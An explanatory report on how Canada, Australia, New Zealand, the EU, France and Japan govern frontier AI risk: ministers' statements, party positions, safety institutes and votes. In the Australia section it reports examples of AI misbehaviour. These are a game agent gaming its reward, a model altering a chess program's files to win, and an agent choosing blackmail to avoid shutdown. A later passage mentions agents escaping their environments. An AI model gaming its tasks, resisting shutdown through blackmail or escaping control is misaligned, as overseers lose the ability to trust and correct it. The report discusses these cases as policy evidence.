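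Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 5 February 2026 that his policy had three parts, "build, empower and protect", and that "sovereignty is a form of safety" (*Evidence, Number 026*, 2026). The first two parts covered data centres, companies, research and skills, and the third included the institute. The government was spending $2 billion on computing power for Canadian firms and researchers, 40 times what it had given the institute.

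A country with its own data centres and developers is better prepared if the US government cuts off an American model, as it did in June 2026. This sovereignty does not protect against loss of control, because a Canadian model that escaped its operators would be as dangerous as an American one.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, which campaigns for Quebec's independence, asked Solomon at the same hearing what he would do about artificial superintelligence. Solomon replied that Bengio and Hinton were worried but that Rich Sutton, who runs the national AI institute in Alberta, disagreed. He said the government's job was to be neither cheerleader nor doomsayer. Thériault said the experts were disagreeing about how many bullets were in the chamber in a game of Russian roulette. He then asked whether Solomon recommended a pause and would work with other countries to prevent a race to superintelligence.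 Solomon pointed to the $50 million for the safety institute.

Thériault wanted to know how large the danger would have to be before Canada did more than fund research. Solomon said, correctly, that there is no consensus on how large the danger is, but he never answered Thériault's question.

The government's national AI strategy, published in early June, gave the institute a further $50 million, but Solomon still talked mostly about adoption. In *Q&A*, an interview published in July (Nichols, 2026), he explained why Ottawa wanted Canadians to use AI and why the country needed its own alternatives to foreign technology.

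### Canada after the September warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September put the minister under pressure to say more. He first responded that solutions existed, according to the headline of The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A week later, at a conference in Montreal, he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he said only, "We take all the risks seriously," according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

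Canada and Germany plan to invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a new kind of AI that is trustworthy from the start. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) gives Canada's contribution as $150 million, three times the Canadian AI Safety Institute's original budget. If the research succeeds, it could protect people everywhere, but only if the leading AI companies adopt the method, and neither Bengio nor the Canadian government can make them do so.

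Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, appeared on the same Montreal panel and attacked the American companies' call for a slowdown. He called it a "red flag" that Anthropic wanted looser competition rules so that developers could work together on safety, and he accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to stop others from catching up. He also dismissed estimates of a 10% chance of extinction as gut feeling presented as measurement. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere is one of the smaller rivals that strict rules might hurt, and the government has given it $240 million towards a data centre.

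Carney concentrated on other governments, and in mid-September he proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 founded in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree standards and review whether members follow them. It has no legal power over banks, so it relies on national regulators to impose its standards. Most countries have no such regulator for AI. When reporters asked about Carney's effort on 23 September, Solomon would not claim leadership of it and talked about Canada's planned rules for chatbots and the money for Bengio.

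By 10 November Solomon was describing the danger more plainly. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) reports that he called the alignment problem "a real concern" and explained it as AI that "goes rogue" and does something its makers did not expect. He said the institute dealt with model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting, and that Canada was working with Britain on alignment. The new laws he mentioned would let people have their data deleted and deepfakes taken down, and would stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices. He also promised a digital regulator with "teeth". None of this, as he described it, would require a developer to submit a frontier model for testing or delay its release.

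### Where Canada's parties stand

The Bloc Québécois has gone furthest. Martin Champoux signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can escape human oversight and compromise national security by itself. Support from a whole parliamentary party is unusual, because support for a ban in Britain and the United States has come from individual members. Signing a campaign group's statement still commits the Bloc to less than a vote or a manifesto would. The Bloc is also a small party that runs candidates only in Quebec, so it will not be the party negotiating such an agreement.

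Steady lobbying produced the statement. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. On 1 December 2025 a witness named Leahy had told MPs that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its own soil, according to the House of Commons of Canada. At another hearing, Thériault said he had been struck by "the way we can lose control", according to openparliament.ca.

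Liberals and Conservatives signed as individuals. The three Liberals included Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, both former cabinet ministers. The four Conservative MPs were William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen. Four senators also signed.

In the official Conservative response to the government's announcement of its strategy, deputy leader Melissa Lantsman said that Canada's first AI strategy, from 2017, had delivered nothing and that the new one lacked detail. She objected to threats to privacy in other Liberal bills, doubted the promise of 90,000 jobs, asked what the planned $2.4 billion would achieve and said she wanted Canadian technology to stay in Canadian hands. She called for answers on safety and security but did not mention frontier models, catastrophic risk or the institute. Conservative MPs had asked Solomon similar questions in February,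 about a tax authority chatbot that was usually wrong, public money that went through Cohere to an American company, and the electricity that data centres use.

These are legitimate questions for an opposition to ask, and voters can judge them more easily than the chance of losing control of AI. But with the opposition focused on them, neither of the two parties likely to govern Canada has said under what conditions it would restrict a frontier developer.

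The New Democrats called the strategy "reckless and inadequate" on 9 June (Strickland, 2026, *NDP MP Calls Federal AI Strategy 'Superficial'*). That criticism does not commit the party to any particular rule for frontier AI, and no New Democrat signed the ControlAI statement. The party had too few MPs after the 2025 election to keep official status in the Commons, so it lost its place on the committee where Thériault questioned the minister.

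### Australia gives up its guardrails

Australia came closer than Canada to a law aimed at general-purpose models. In September 2024 Ed Husic, industry minister in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Among other things, the guardrails would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to manage risks, test models before and after release, keep records, make sure people could intervene, and show that they complied.

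Husic classed AI as high risk if it was used in ways that could harm people, such as helping to decide who gets a job, or if it was an advanced general-purpose model, because nobody could foresee everything people might do with one. A frontier model would therefore have come under the rules because of its abilities alone, before it had harmed anyone. Husic offered three ways to make the guardrails binding: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that existing regulators would apply, or passing a single AI act.

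A Senate committee with a Labor chair supported a single law that November. Six months later Labor won a second term with a larger majority, and Husic lost his place in the ministry. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had checked where existing law fell short. Husic continued to argue for an AI act.

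Australia's Labor government left the mandatory guardrails out of its National AI Plan of December 2025. It decided to rely on existing laws and regulators, and to spend about 30 million Australian dollars on an AI Safety Institute. Labor made this change by choice, since it had not lost power or faced a hostile parliament. It was looking for ways to raise productivity at the time.

### Charlton's argument that safety helps innovation

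Andrew Charlton gave the fullest defence of the new policy in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he delivered in Sydney in mid-2026 as assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. He said he wanted to "bury the idea that safety and innovation are rivals".

Charlton argued that public trust in AI was low, and that hospitals, classrooms and government services would use AI only if people accepted it there. People would accept it more readily if it did less harm, so safety would increase its use, and a country that built safety in early would gain most. He concluded that at this stage the trade-off between regulation and innovation was smaller than people might think.

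This works well for harms that people can see. A hospital that hears of a diagnostic tool making dangerous mistakes will buy a different one, so the maker has a reason to fix it. It works less well for the frontier risks that were the main subject of his speech. Customers cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, so a dangerous model can still be widely trusted. Making a model safe may delay its developer by months and win it no extra customers, which is why Dario Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down together.

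Charlton was unusually direct about those risks for a member of a government. He said the defining question was whether humans would remain in control of what AI does, and he ranked misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, above the other frontier dangers. He gave three examples:

- In 2016 an AI that OpenAI had trained to win points in a boat-racing game found that it could score more by circling in a lagoon, on fire, than by finishing the race.
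- In 2025 a leading model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces, and forced its opponent to resign.
- In a simulated company, an AI agent that learned an executive was about to shut it down, and was also having an affair, chose blackmail in 96% of trials.

He added that researchers had designed the last case to provoke such behaviour. He also argued that governments must respond to frontier risks before the proof is complete, because by then it may be too late. The heads of the British institute made the same argument to Andy Burnham in November.

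Charlton compared AI to aviation: "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." The comparison counts against his own government's policy, because an aviation authority can ground aircraft, whereas Charlton said the new institute would work with regulators "without being a regulator itself". Husic's guardrails, which would have required companies to prove compliance, were closer to airworthiness certification.

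### What the Australian institute does

Charlton gave the institute three goals: to test new models and applications, to help regulators and government agencies respond to new abilities and risks, and to represent Australia's interests in international work on AI safety. Kate Conroy heads the institute, and some of its staff came from the British institute and Google DeepMind. Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

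Two early projects suit a country that uses more AI than it builds. Australia's AI safety institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an independent Australian research body, to study how large numbers of AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, in which every driver may follow the rules and still end up in a jam. A malicious instruction could also spread from agent to agent. Researchers can study these problems without owning a frontier model, and Australian firms will face them as soon as they all use such agents. The national science agency, CSIRO, leads the second project with help from British partners. Its researchers are looking for ways to check systems that are too capable for people to supervise step by step.

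In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. This saves a new institute years of learning, but it also makes Australia partly dependent on British access to new models, which the White House briefly interrupted in September.

Existing regulators keep the legal powers. The government believes that the bodies responsible for consumer law, medical devices, workplaces and online safety already know their fields and can act faster than a new authority. Charlton called this "faster rules", not fewer. This approach should work when a frontier model causes a familiar kind of harm, but none of those regulators is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release. In July Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is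 about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026). He said the office would replace an "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector" approach, which suggests he saw gaps in the policy Charlton was defending.

### The Coalition, the Greens and the independents

Australia's other parties set out their differences in the Senate committee's report of November 2024. Senators from the conservative Liberal-National Coalition thought the greatest dangers of AI were to cybersecurity, national security and democratic institutions. They opposed rules that would hinder jobs and productivity, and they rejected the majority's view that AI systems affecting people at work should count as high-risk. The Greens' David Shoebridge complained that the committee had not recommended an overall strategy to bring Australia into line with places such as Europe and California.

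The Coalition named a catastrophic kind of risk but was wary of broad regulation, while the Greens wanted more regulation for a wider range of harms. Neither asked for a pause or a ban. Both positions predate the 2025 election and the warnings of September 2026, so they are weak evidence of what either party would support now.

Australian independents have introduced bills to address harms that are already happening. In July 2025 Kate Chaney proposed making it a crime to possess AI tools designed to create child abuse material. That November Senator David Pocock introduced a bill to give people rights over deepfakes of their face and voice. The government did not later treat either aim as a reason for a general AI law, and neither bill would have restricted frontier developers.

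### New Zealand's election

New Zealand's coalition government, led by Christopher Luxon of the National Party, published its AI strategy in July 2025. The government called its approach "light-touch" and expected the country to be good at adopting tools from abroad. The country had no AI law and no safety institute. In mid-2026 Luxon urged a business audience to use Anthropic's Claude and disrupt themselves before global events did. His finance minister hoped AI would help make up for the loss of 8,700 public service jobs.

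In early August The Spinoff found that only the Greens had published any AI policy for New Zealand's election on 7 November, and that policy was about data centres. Warnings about human extinction followed six weeks later, and Manhire (2026), in *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*, asked how the country should respond to serious people putting "troubling odds" on AI wiping out humanity. The parties mostly addressed other issues. The table is based on News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), published on 26 October, when advance voting opened.

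| Party | National body | Main AI pledges or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| National | No separate AI office or safety agency | Keep the 2025 strategy; data centres must bring their own power |
| Labour | An Office of AI in the prime minister's department; an online safety regulator | A person accountable for government decisions about access to services; payment for creators; a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography |
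| Greens | An AI office that would grow into an independent AI Commission | No fully automated decisions on important matters in public services; audits of high-risk algorithms; no autonomous weapons |
| ACT | No new regulator; someone in government to watch developments abroad | A member's bill against harmful deepfakes |

Penny Simmonds, National's technology spokesperson, said the strategy was proportionate to the risks and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". She wanted New Zealand to be a fast follower of good practice. This is a sensible way for a small country to avoid bad laws, provided somebody monitors the countries it follows. David Seymour of ACT, a free-market party in the coalition, wanted an official to do this. But a country can learn from accidents elsewhere only if those accidents are small enough to recover from, so the approach suits deepfakes better than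 loss of control over AI.

Labour launched its plan on 9 September, the week of Coxon's resignation. In *Labour’s AI plan*, Oliver (2026) called the plan comprehensive, and it covered schools, small firms, copyright and electricity. In *Election 2026* (2026), the statement that accompanied the launch, the New Zealand Labour Party accused National of letting big technology companies make the decisions. The statement promised protection from "harmful uses of AI" but did not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models.

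The Greens came closest to addressing frontier AI risk. On 12 October their co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick launched a plan called "Safe, sovereign AI" with the slogan "we don't work for AI", which the Otago Daily Times used as its headline. The plan's independent commission, which would have the power to audit high-risk algorithms, could one day examine frontier models. However, the party's reasons for the plan were fairness, public services, energy and dependence on foreign suppliers. Its call in July for a one-year pause applied to data centre permits, not to AI development.

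Several parties gave voters little information about their AI policies. *2026 Election Q&A* (Almeida, 2026), a science questionnaire published on 9 September, included questions on AI. National and Te Pāti Māori missed the deadline, ACT declined to take part, and New Zealand First said many of its policies were not final. None of the bodies in the table would have been responsible for testing frontier models, so none of these four parties had proposed an AI safety institute when New Zealand voted.

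### Powers that work on imported models

A country that imports frontier models cannot copy every power that a country with its own developers might want. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed what the British government lacked, including a legal right to examine models, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reports, controls on training and on companies' internal use of their models, and a power to stop. Controls on training and internal use would achieve almost nothing in New Zealand, because nobody there trains a frontier model. The other powers could work if the government applied them to models sold or used in the country.

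Compulsory incident reporting is probably the most useful of these for Canada and Australia. Either government could require any company that sells a frontier model in its country to report serious failures wherever they occur. Complying would take little extra work, because the company would already have to collect most of that information for California or New York. The institute would then no longer have to rely on foreign partners or the press to learn about accidents.

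A right to examine models before release would be harder to enforce. Canada has about 40 million people, Australia fewer than 30 million and New Zealand about 5 million, and a company facing a strict rule might release its model later in those countries. Companies would find it harder to ignore several countries acting together, which is a practical reason for Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada. An institute can test a model without permission if its weights are public, but by then it can only warn people about the risks it finds.

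Without regulating developers, governments can also refuse to buy a model for a hospital, power grid or tax office until an institute has examined it. Charlton came close to proposing such a rule when he said that unaligned systems should not enter critical infrastructure. The rule would protect against accidents within the country, but it would not prevent a criminal from using the same model or a laboratory in California from losing control of a new one.

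That limit helps explain why parties in these countries talk so little about catastrophic risk. A minister who promises to keep superintelligence under control cannot do it alone, and will be held responsible for the failure. A national parliament can keep a promise about deepfakes or electricity bills. Parties also have a reason to talk about data centres, because the people who live near them vote.

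Opposition parties have less excuse for saying nothing about foreign policy. Canada and Australia both belong to the G20, where Burnham wants to agree his guardrails in 2027, and Canada also belongs to the G7. An opposition party in either country could say whether it would support the guardrails, a verified pause or a treaty against superintelligence, with little harm to its national industry. The Bloc has taken a position of this kind.

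## The European Union: party groups, the AI Office and France's institute

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models have legal duties, which the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand access to models and order changes, while the British, American, Canadian and Australian institutes need a company's consent to test a model before release. But the Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also wants more investment and fewer rules.

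### The frontier rules in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI. For example, a system that helps decide who gets a job counts as high-risk, whatever model it runs on. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and puts the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes this as a risk that comes from the models' special abilities and can spread widely, with serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

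That is broader than catastrophic risk, but it includes it. The Act's introduction mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and the same "unintended issues of control" that governments had named at Bletchley Park. The rules work as follows:

1. **Threshold.** The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold.
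2. **Duties.** The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.
3. **Enforcement.** The AI Office can demand documents, examine the model and order the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market.
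4. **Fines.** WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore have to pay €1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details and names four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

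The AI Act has two gaps that matter for frontier risk. Developers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, so the office may have to act after Europeans have started using it. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A company in California that used a new model only for its own research might escape most of the rules, although recursive self-improvement would probably begin with that kind of internal use.

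The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The office is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency. It can therefore draw on a large legal staff, but the politicians above it also have to consider trade with the United States. In 2025 Donald Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

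### The vote of 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some after the release of ChatGPT, and national governments resisted them most strongly. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate uses, and that codes of conduct would be enough for the models themselves. France had a young developer to protect in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha. The final compromise kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for the largest models.

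Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups of national parties with similar views. In 2023 these groups argued more about facial recognition than about catastrophic risk. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted to let police use live facial recognition in exceptional cases, such as a search for a missing child. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the Greens and the Left wanted a complete ban. The final text of the AI Act allowed some exceptions.

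On 13 March 2024 Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The EPP, S&D, the liberal Renew group and the Greens had about 490 members between them. Even if all of them voted in favour, more than 30 votes must have come from the Left, the national-conservative European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), the far right or members without a group. The Act had wide support, but members were voting on a long law in which the frontier rules were one chapter.

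Elections in June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, where two new groups then formed: Patriots for Europe, which includes France's National Rally, and the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations, built around the Alternative for Germany. Because both groups are new, neither has a record from votes earlier in 2024 to compare with later ones.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists Parliament's lead negotiators as Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew.

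The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a Commission notice, lists these dates and a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus did not postpone the frontier rules, which had applied to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2025. The AI Office received its enforcement powers a year later, as planned.

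Parliament adopted its first position on the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In the final vote on 16 June 2026, after negotiations with national governments, support fell to 423 votes and abstentions rose to 174. The group totals come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

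| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| ECR (national-conservative) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (nationalist right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

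Most of the abstentions came from the right. In the debate, the ECR's Piotr Müller said the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. Renew and the two groups further right also wanted more simplification, but most of Renew voted for the text. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Both welcomed the ban on sexual images, which may help explain why most Greens voted in favour.

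The Omnibus vote is good evidence of how each group weighs regulation against growth, but it shows little about what each group thinks about loss of control. The Omnibus left the frontier duties in place, so a vote for it was not a vote to relax them, and the Left's opposition does not amount to a demand for stricter control of frontier models.

### Competitiveness becomes the priority

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its own rules. The Commission soon adopted his language. In February 2025, at the Paris summit where JD Vance attacked excessive regulation, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. That week the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made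 it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation.

A year later von der Leyen, a member of the EPP, told Parliament that competitiveness was the foundation of Europe's prosperity, its security and "ultimately of our democracies too" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the European Parliament plenary debate*, 2026). On that view, a rule that slows European companies can itself look like a security risk.

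The American export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, strengthened that view. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as saying the episode showed that Europe could find itself in an "extremely vulnerable position". As in Canada, a home-grown model would protect against another such order but not against loss of control over AI. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it would also add another competitor to the race.

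### Von der Leyen and the call to "pace the frontier"

In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen borrowed the main phrase of Dario Amodei's essay, published four days earlier. She warned of AI agents that had escaped their environments and of the growing dangers of self-improving models. She argued that the heads of the leading companies were saying it was time to slow down, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

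Von der Leyen proposed a meeting with the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that she promised closer work on safety with Canada, Britain and other partners. She called the AI Act a crucial part of the guardrails. She supported a slowdown that the companies would carry out themselves and did not ask for a pause, a ban or any new duty on developers.

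In the same speech, von der Leyen said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," because Europe could gain most by using it well. In 2025 she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. If Europe does not plan to lead at the frontier, slower progress there does it little harm, so she could support Amodei without giving up much of her growth policy. The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists the meeting with the laboratories alongside plans to spread AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing and defence. In the speech itself, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), she also called restarting the economy "our number one priority" and said her 12 simplification packages would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs.

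Von der Leyen's critics raised different objections. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked the Commission's president using a company's slogan. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, pointed out that she was praising guardrails while her Commission loosened digital rules. His complaint applies more to the delayed rules for high-risk systems than to the rules for frontier models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed her directness but said she had not set clear red lines or explained what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. The Commission can legally take such a model off the market, but von der Leyen did not say when she would use that power.

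### The groups after September

Parliament debated international AI rules on 22 October. Several members compared the risks to those of nuclear weapons, and talks with both the United States and China had broad support. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, records what members of four groups wanted.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, went furthest, asking for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those on arms control, with binding rules for the United States and China. His colleague Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay. For S&D, Alex Agius Saliba of Malta also rejected self-regulation and proposed a global forum of the major technological powers. McNamara, of Renew, said Europe had to start talking to those it disagreed with, including China.

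The EPP's speakers took different positions on regulation. Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" because they wanted more rules while European developers fell behind. Axel Voss, a German member, called for international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release. This would go beyond the AI Act, under which developers do most of the testing themselves. The two positions are compatible if the inspections also apply to American and Chinese companies, but Kokalari's argument is hard to reconcile with Europe adopting them first.

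Members also fought over liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. The Commission blamed national governments for blocking the withdrawn liability directive and said that the AI Act and a revised law on defective products partly overlapped with it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied that fines punish a company without compensating its victims. Liability would give developers another reason to be careful, but it works less well for catastrophes, because the damage could far exceed what any company can pay.

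None of the speakers Soares quotes asked for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. The Left and the parties further right gave their speeches on the Omnibus in June, before the warnings from Anthropic's staff, so those speeches are weak evidence of their views on a slowdown.

By November Renew was emphasising investment again. Its members visited a German supercomputer on 11 November, and their message afterwards was "don't give up the AI race". In Renew Europe's *Beating AI defeatism* (2026), the Portuguese member João Cotrim de Figueiredo says that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 78% for the United States, and that it "cannot regulate our way up the AI ladder". The group also complained that state aid rules had stopped two companies from using the publicly funded supercomputer to train a rival to an American model.

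Two days later, the EU's national leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin. Von der Leyen described plans for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, with about €30 billion of investment, and said Europe's wider technological independence would cost €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the leaders would discuss AI again in February 2027.

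### France's institute

The French government announced its institute on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is called the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), or national institute for AI evaluation and security. *Sécurité* can mean either security or safety, as in *sécurité routière* (road safety). France could therefore join a network of "safety" institutes without adopting that English word, which Britain and the United States later dropped from their institutes' names.

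INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of digital experts who assist regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's department for business. Its mandate is to study risks to national security, help apply AI rules, and assess models' performance and reliability. This arrangement combines security and industrial policy, whereas Britain had separated testing AI from promoting it in 2023.

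The government did not make INESIA a separate legal entity and gave it no regulatory power, so it cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. This matters less in France than it would in Britain, because the AI Office can force a developer to hand over a model and the Commission can restrict the model's sale. If INESIA found a serious danger, it could pass its evidence to Brussels. The weakness of this arrangement is that the warning would help only if the AI Office acted on it quickly.

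### The French parties before 2027

France will elect a president in April 2027, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. His camp has put growth and independence first for years. In December 2023 he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. After the Dublin meeting in November 2026 he again called for more investment and faster decisions, and said he wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe.

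In September, his economy and finance minister, Roland Lescure, rejected the American call for a slowdown. He said a company in first place was obviously acting out of self-interest when it wanted everyone behind it to slow down. Mistral, France's leading developer, accused some industry leaders of using the moment to get rules that would hold back competitors. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported both statements in *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026), which quotes only European critics of the proposal.

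Lescure's objection is stronger against limits that apply to companies behind the frontier as well as those at it. If only the companies at the frontier have to slow down, as Amodei proposed, Mistral gains time to catch up.

For the other parties, the Omnibus vote is the most useful record. Of France's members, 7 voted for the text, 9 voted against and 57 abstained. According to *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026), the French members of Renew, who include Macron's party, and the French Socialists mostly abstained, though some Socialists voted against. At most four did so, since the whole S&D group cast only four votes against.

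The National Rally has 30 of France's 81 seats and must account for a large share of the abstentions. The Republicans, who sit with the almost unanimous EPP, probably cast most of the seven votes in favour. France Unbowed, the main French party in the Left group, probably cast most of the nine against. If so, few French Greens voted in favour, and most of them seem to have departed from their group's line.

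These votes show how the French parties differ on simplifying the AI Act, but they provide little evidence of whether a future president would support a slowdown or a treaty. An abstention is especially hard to interpret, because the National Rally's group wanted the rules loosened further and the Socialists did not. The next president will represent France among the EU's leaders and, with a majority in the National Assembly, could reorganise INESIA without passing a law. Weakening the AI Act's frontier rules would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments.

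## Japan and South Korea: promotion laws and safety institutes

Japan and South Korea each opened an AI safety institute in 2024 and then passed a law whose main purpose is to promote AI. Only South Korea's law puts specific duties on developers of very large models. Both institutes still have their original names, even though the Democratic Party took over South Korea's government from the conservative People Power Party in June 2025.

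### Japan's small institute

As G7 chair in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI. The government, led by the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 to build on that work.

A council of 12 ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, sets policy for J-AISI. Five research and technical bodies supply expertise, and one of them, an IT agency under the economy ministry, houses the secretariat. An overview by J-AISI (2026) lists three tasks, none of which involves giving orders to companies: supporting the government with research and standards, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan, and working towards international agreement. Akiko Murakami, the executive director, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

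J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at the British institute. Its own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as a "virtual organization" whose layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The report also says that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit.

Japan's AI Safety Institute mostly helps businesses that use AI. It has published guides to evaluation and red teaming, and in September 2025 it released free software that companies can use to test their systems. That October, it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. Its definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security, transparency, and physical, psychological and economic risks to society. A catastrophe would count as a physical risk, but the definition does not single out weapons or loss of control.

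### The LDP's draft and the law it passed

The LDP had considered much stricter rules. In February 2024, the month the institute opened, a party working group published an outline for a law on "responsible AI". The government would have designated the developers of certain frontier models and required them to test for serious risks, partly with outside red teams, share what they learned and report to the state. Companies that disobeyed would have faced penalties. Two months later the party's AI white paper set the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world and reserved binding rules for the gravest risks. In both papers the LDP treated extreme risk as a reason to regulate a few developers lightly rather than slow them down.

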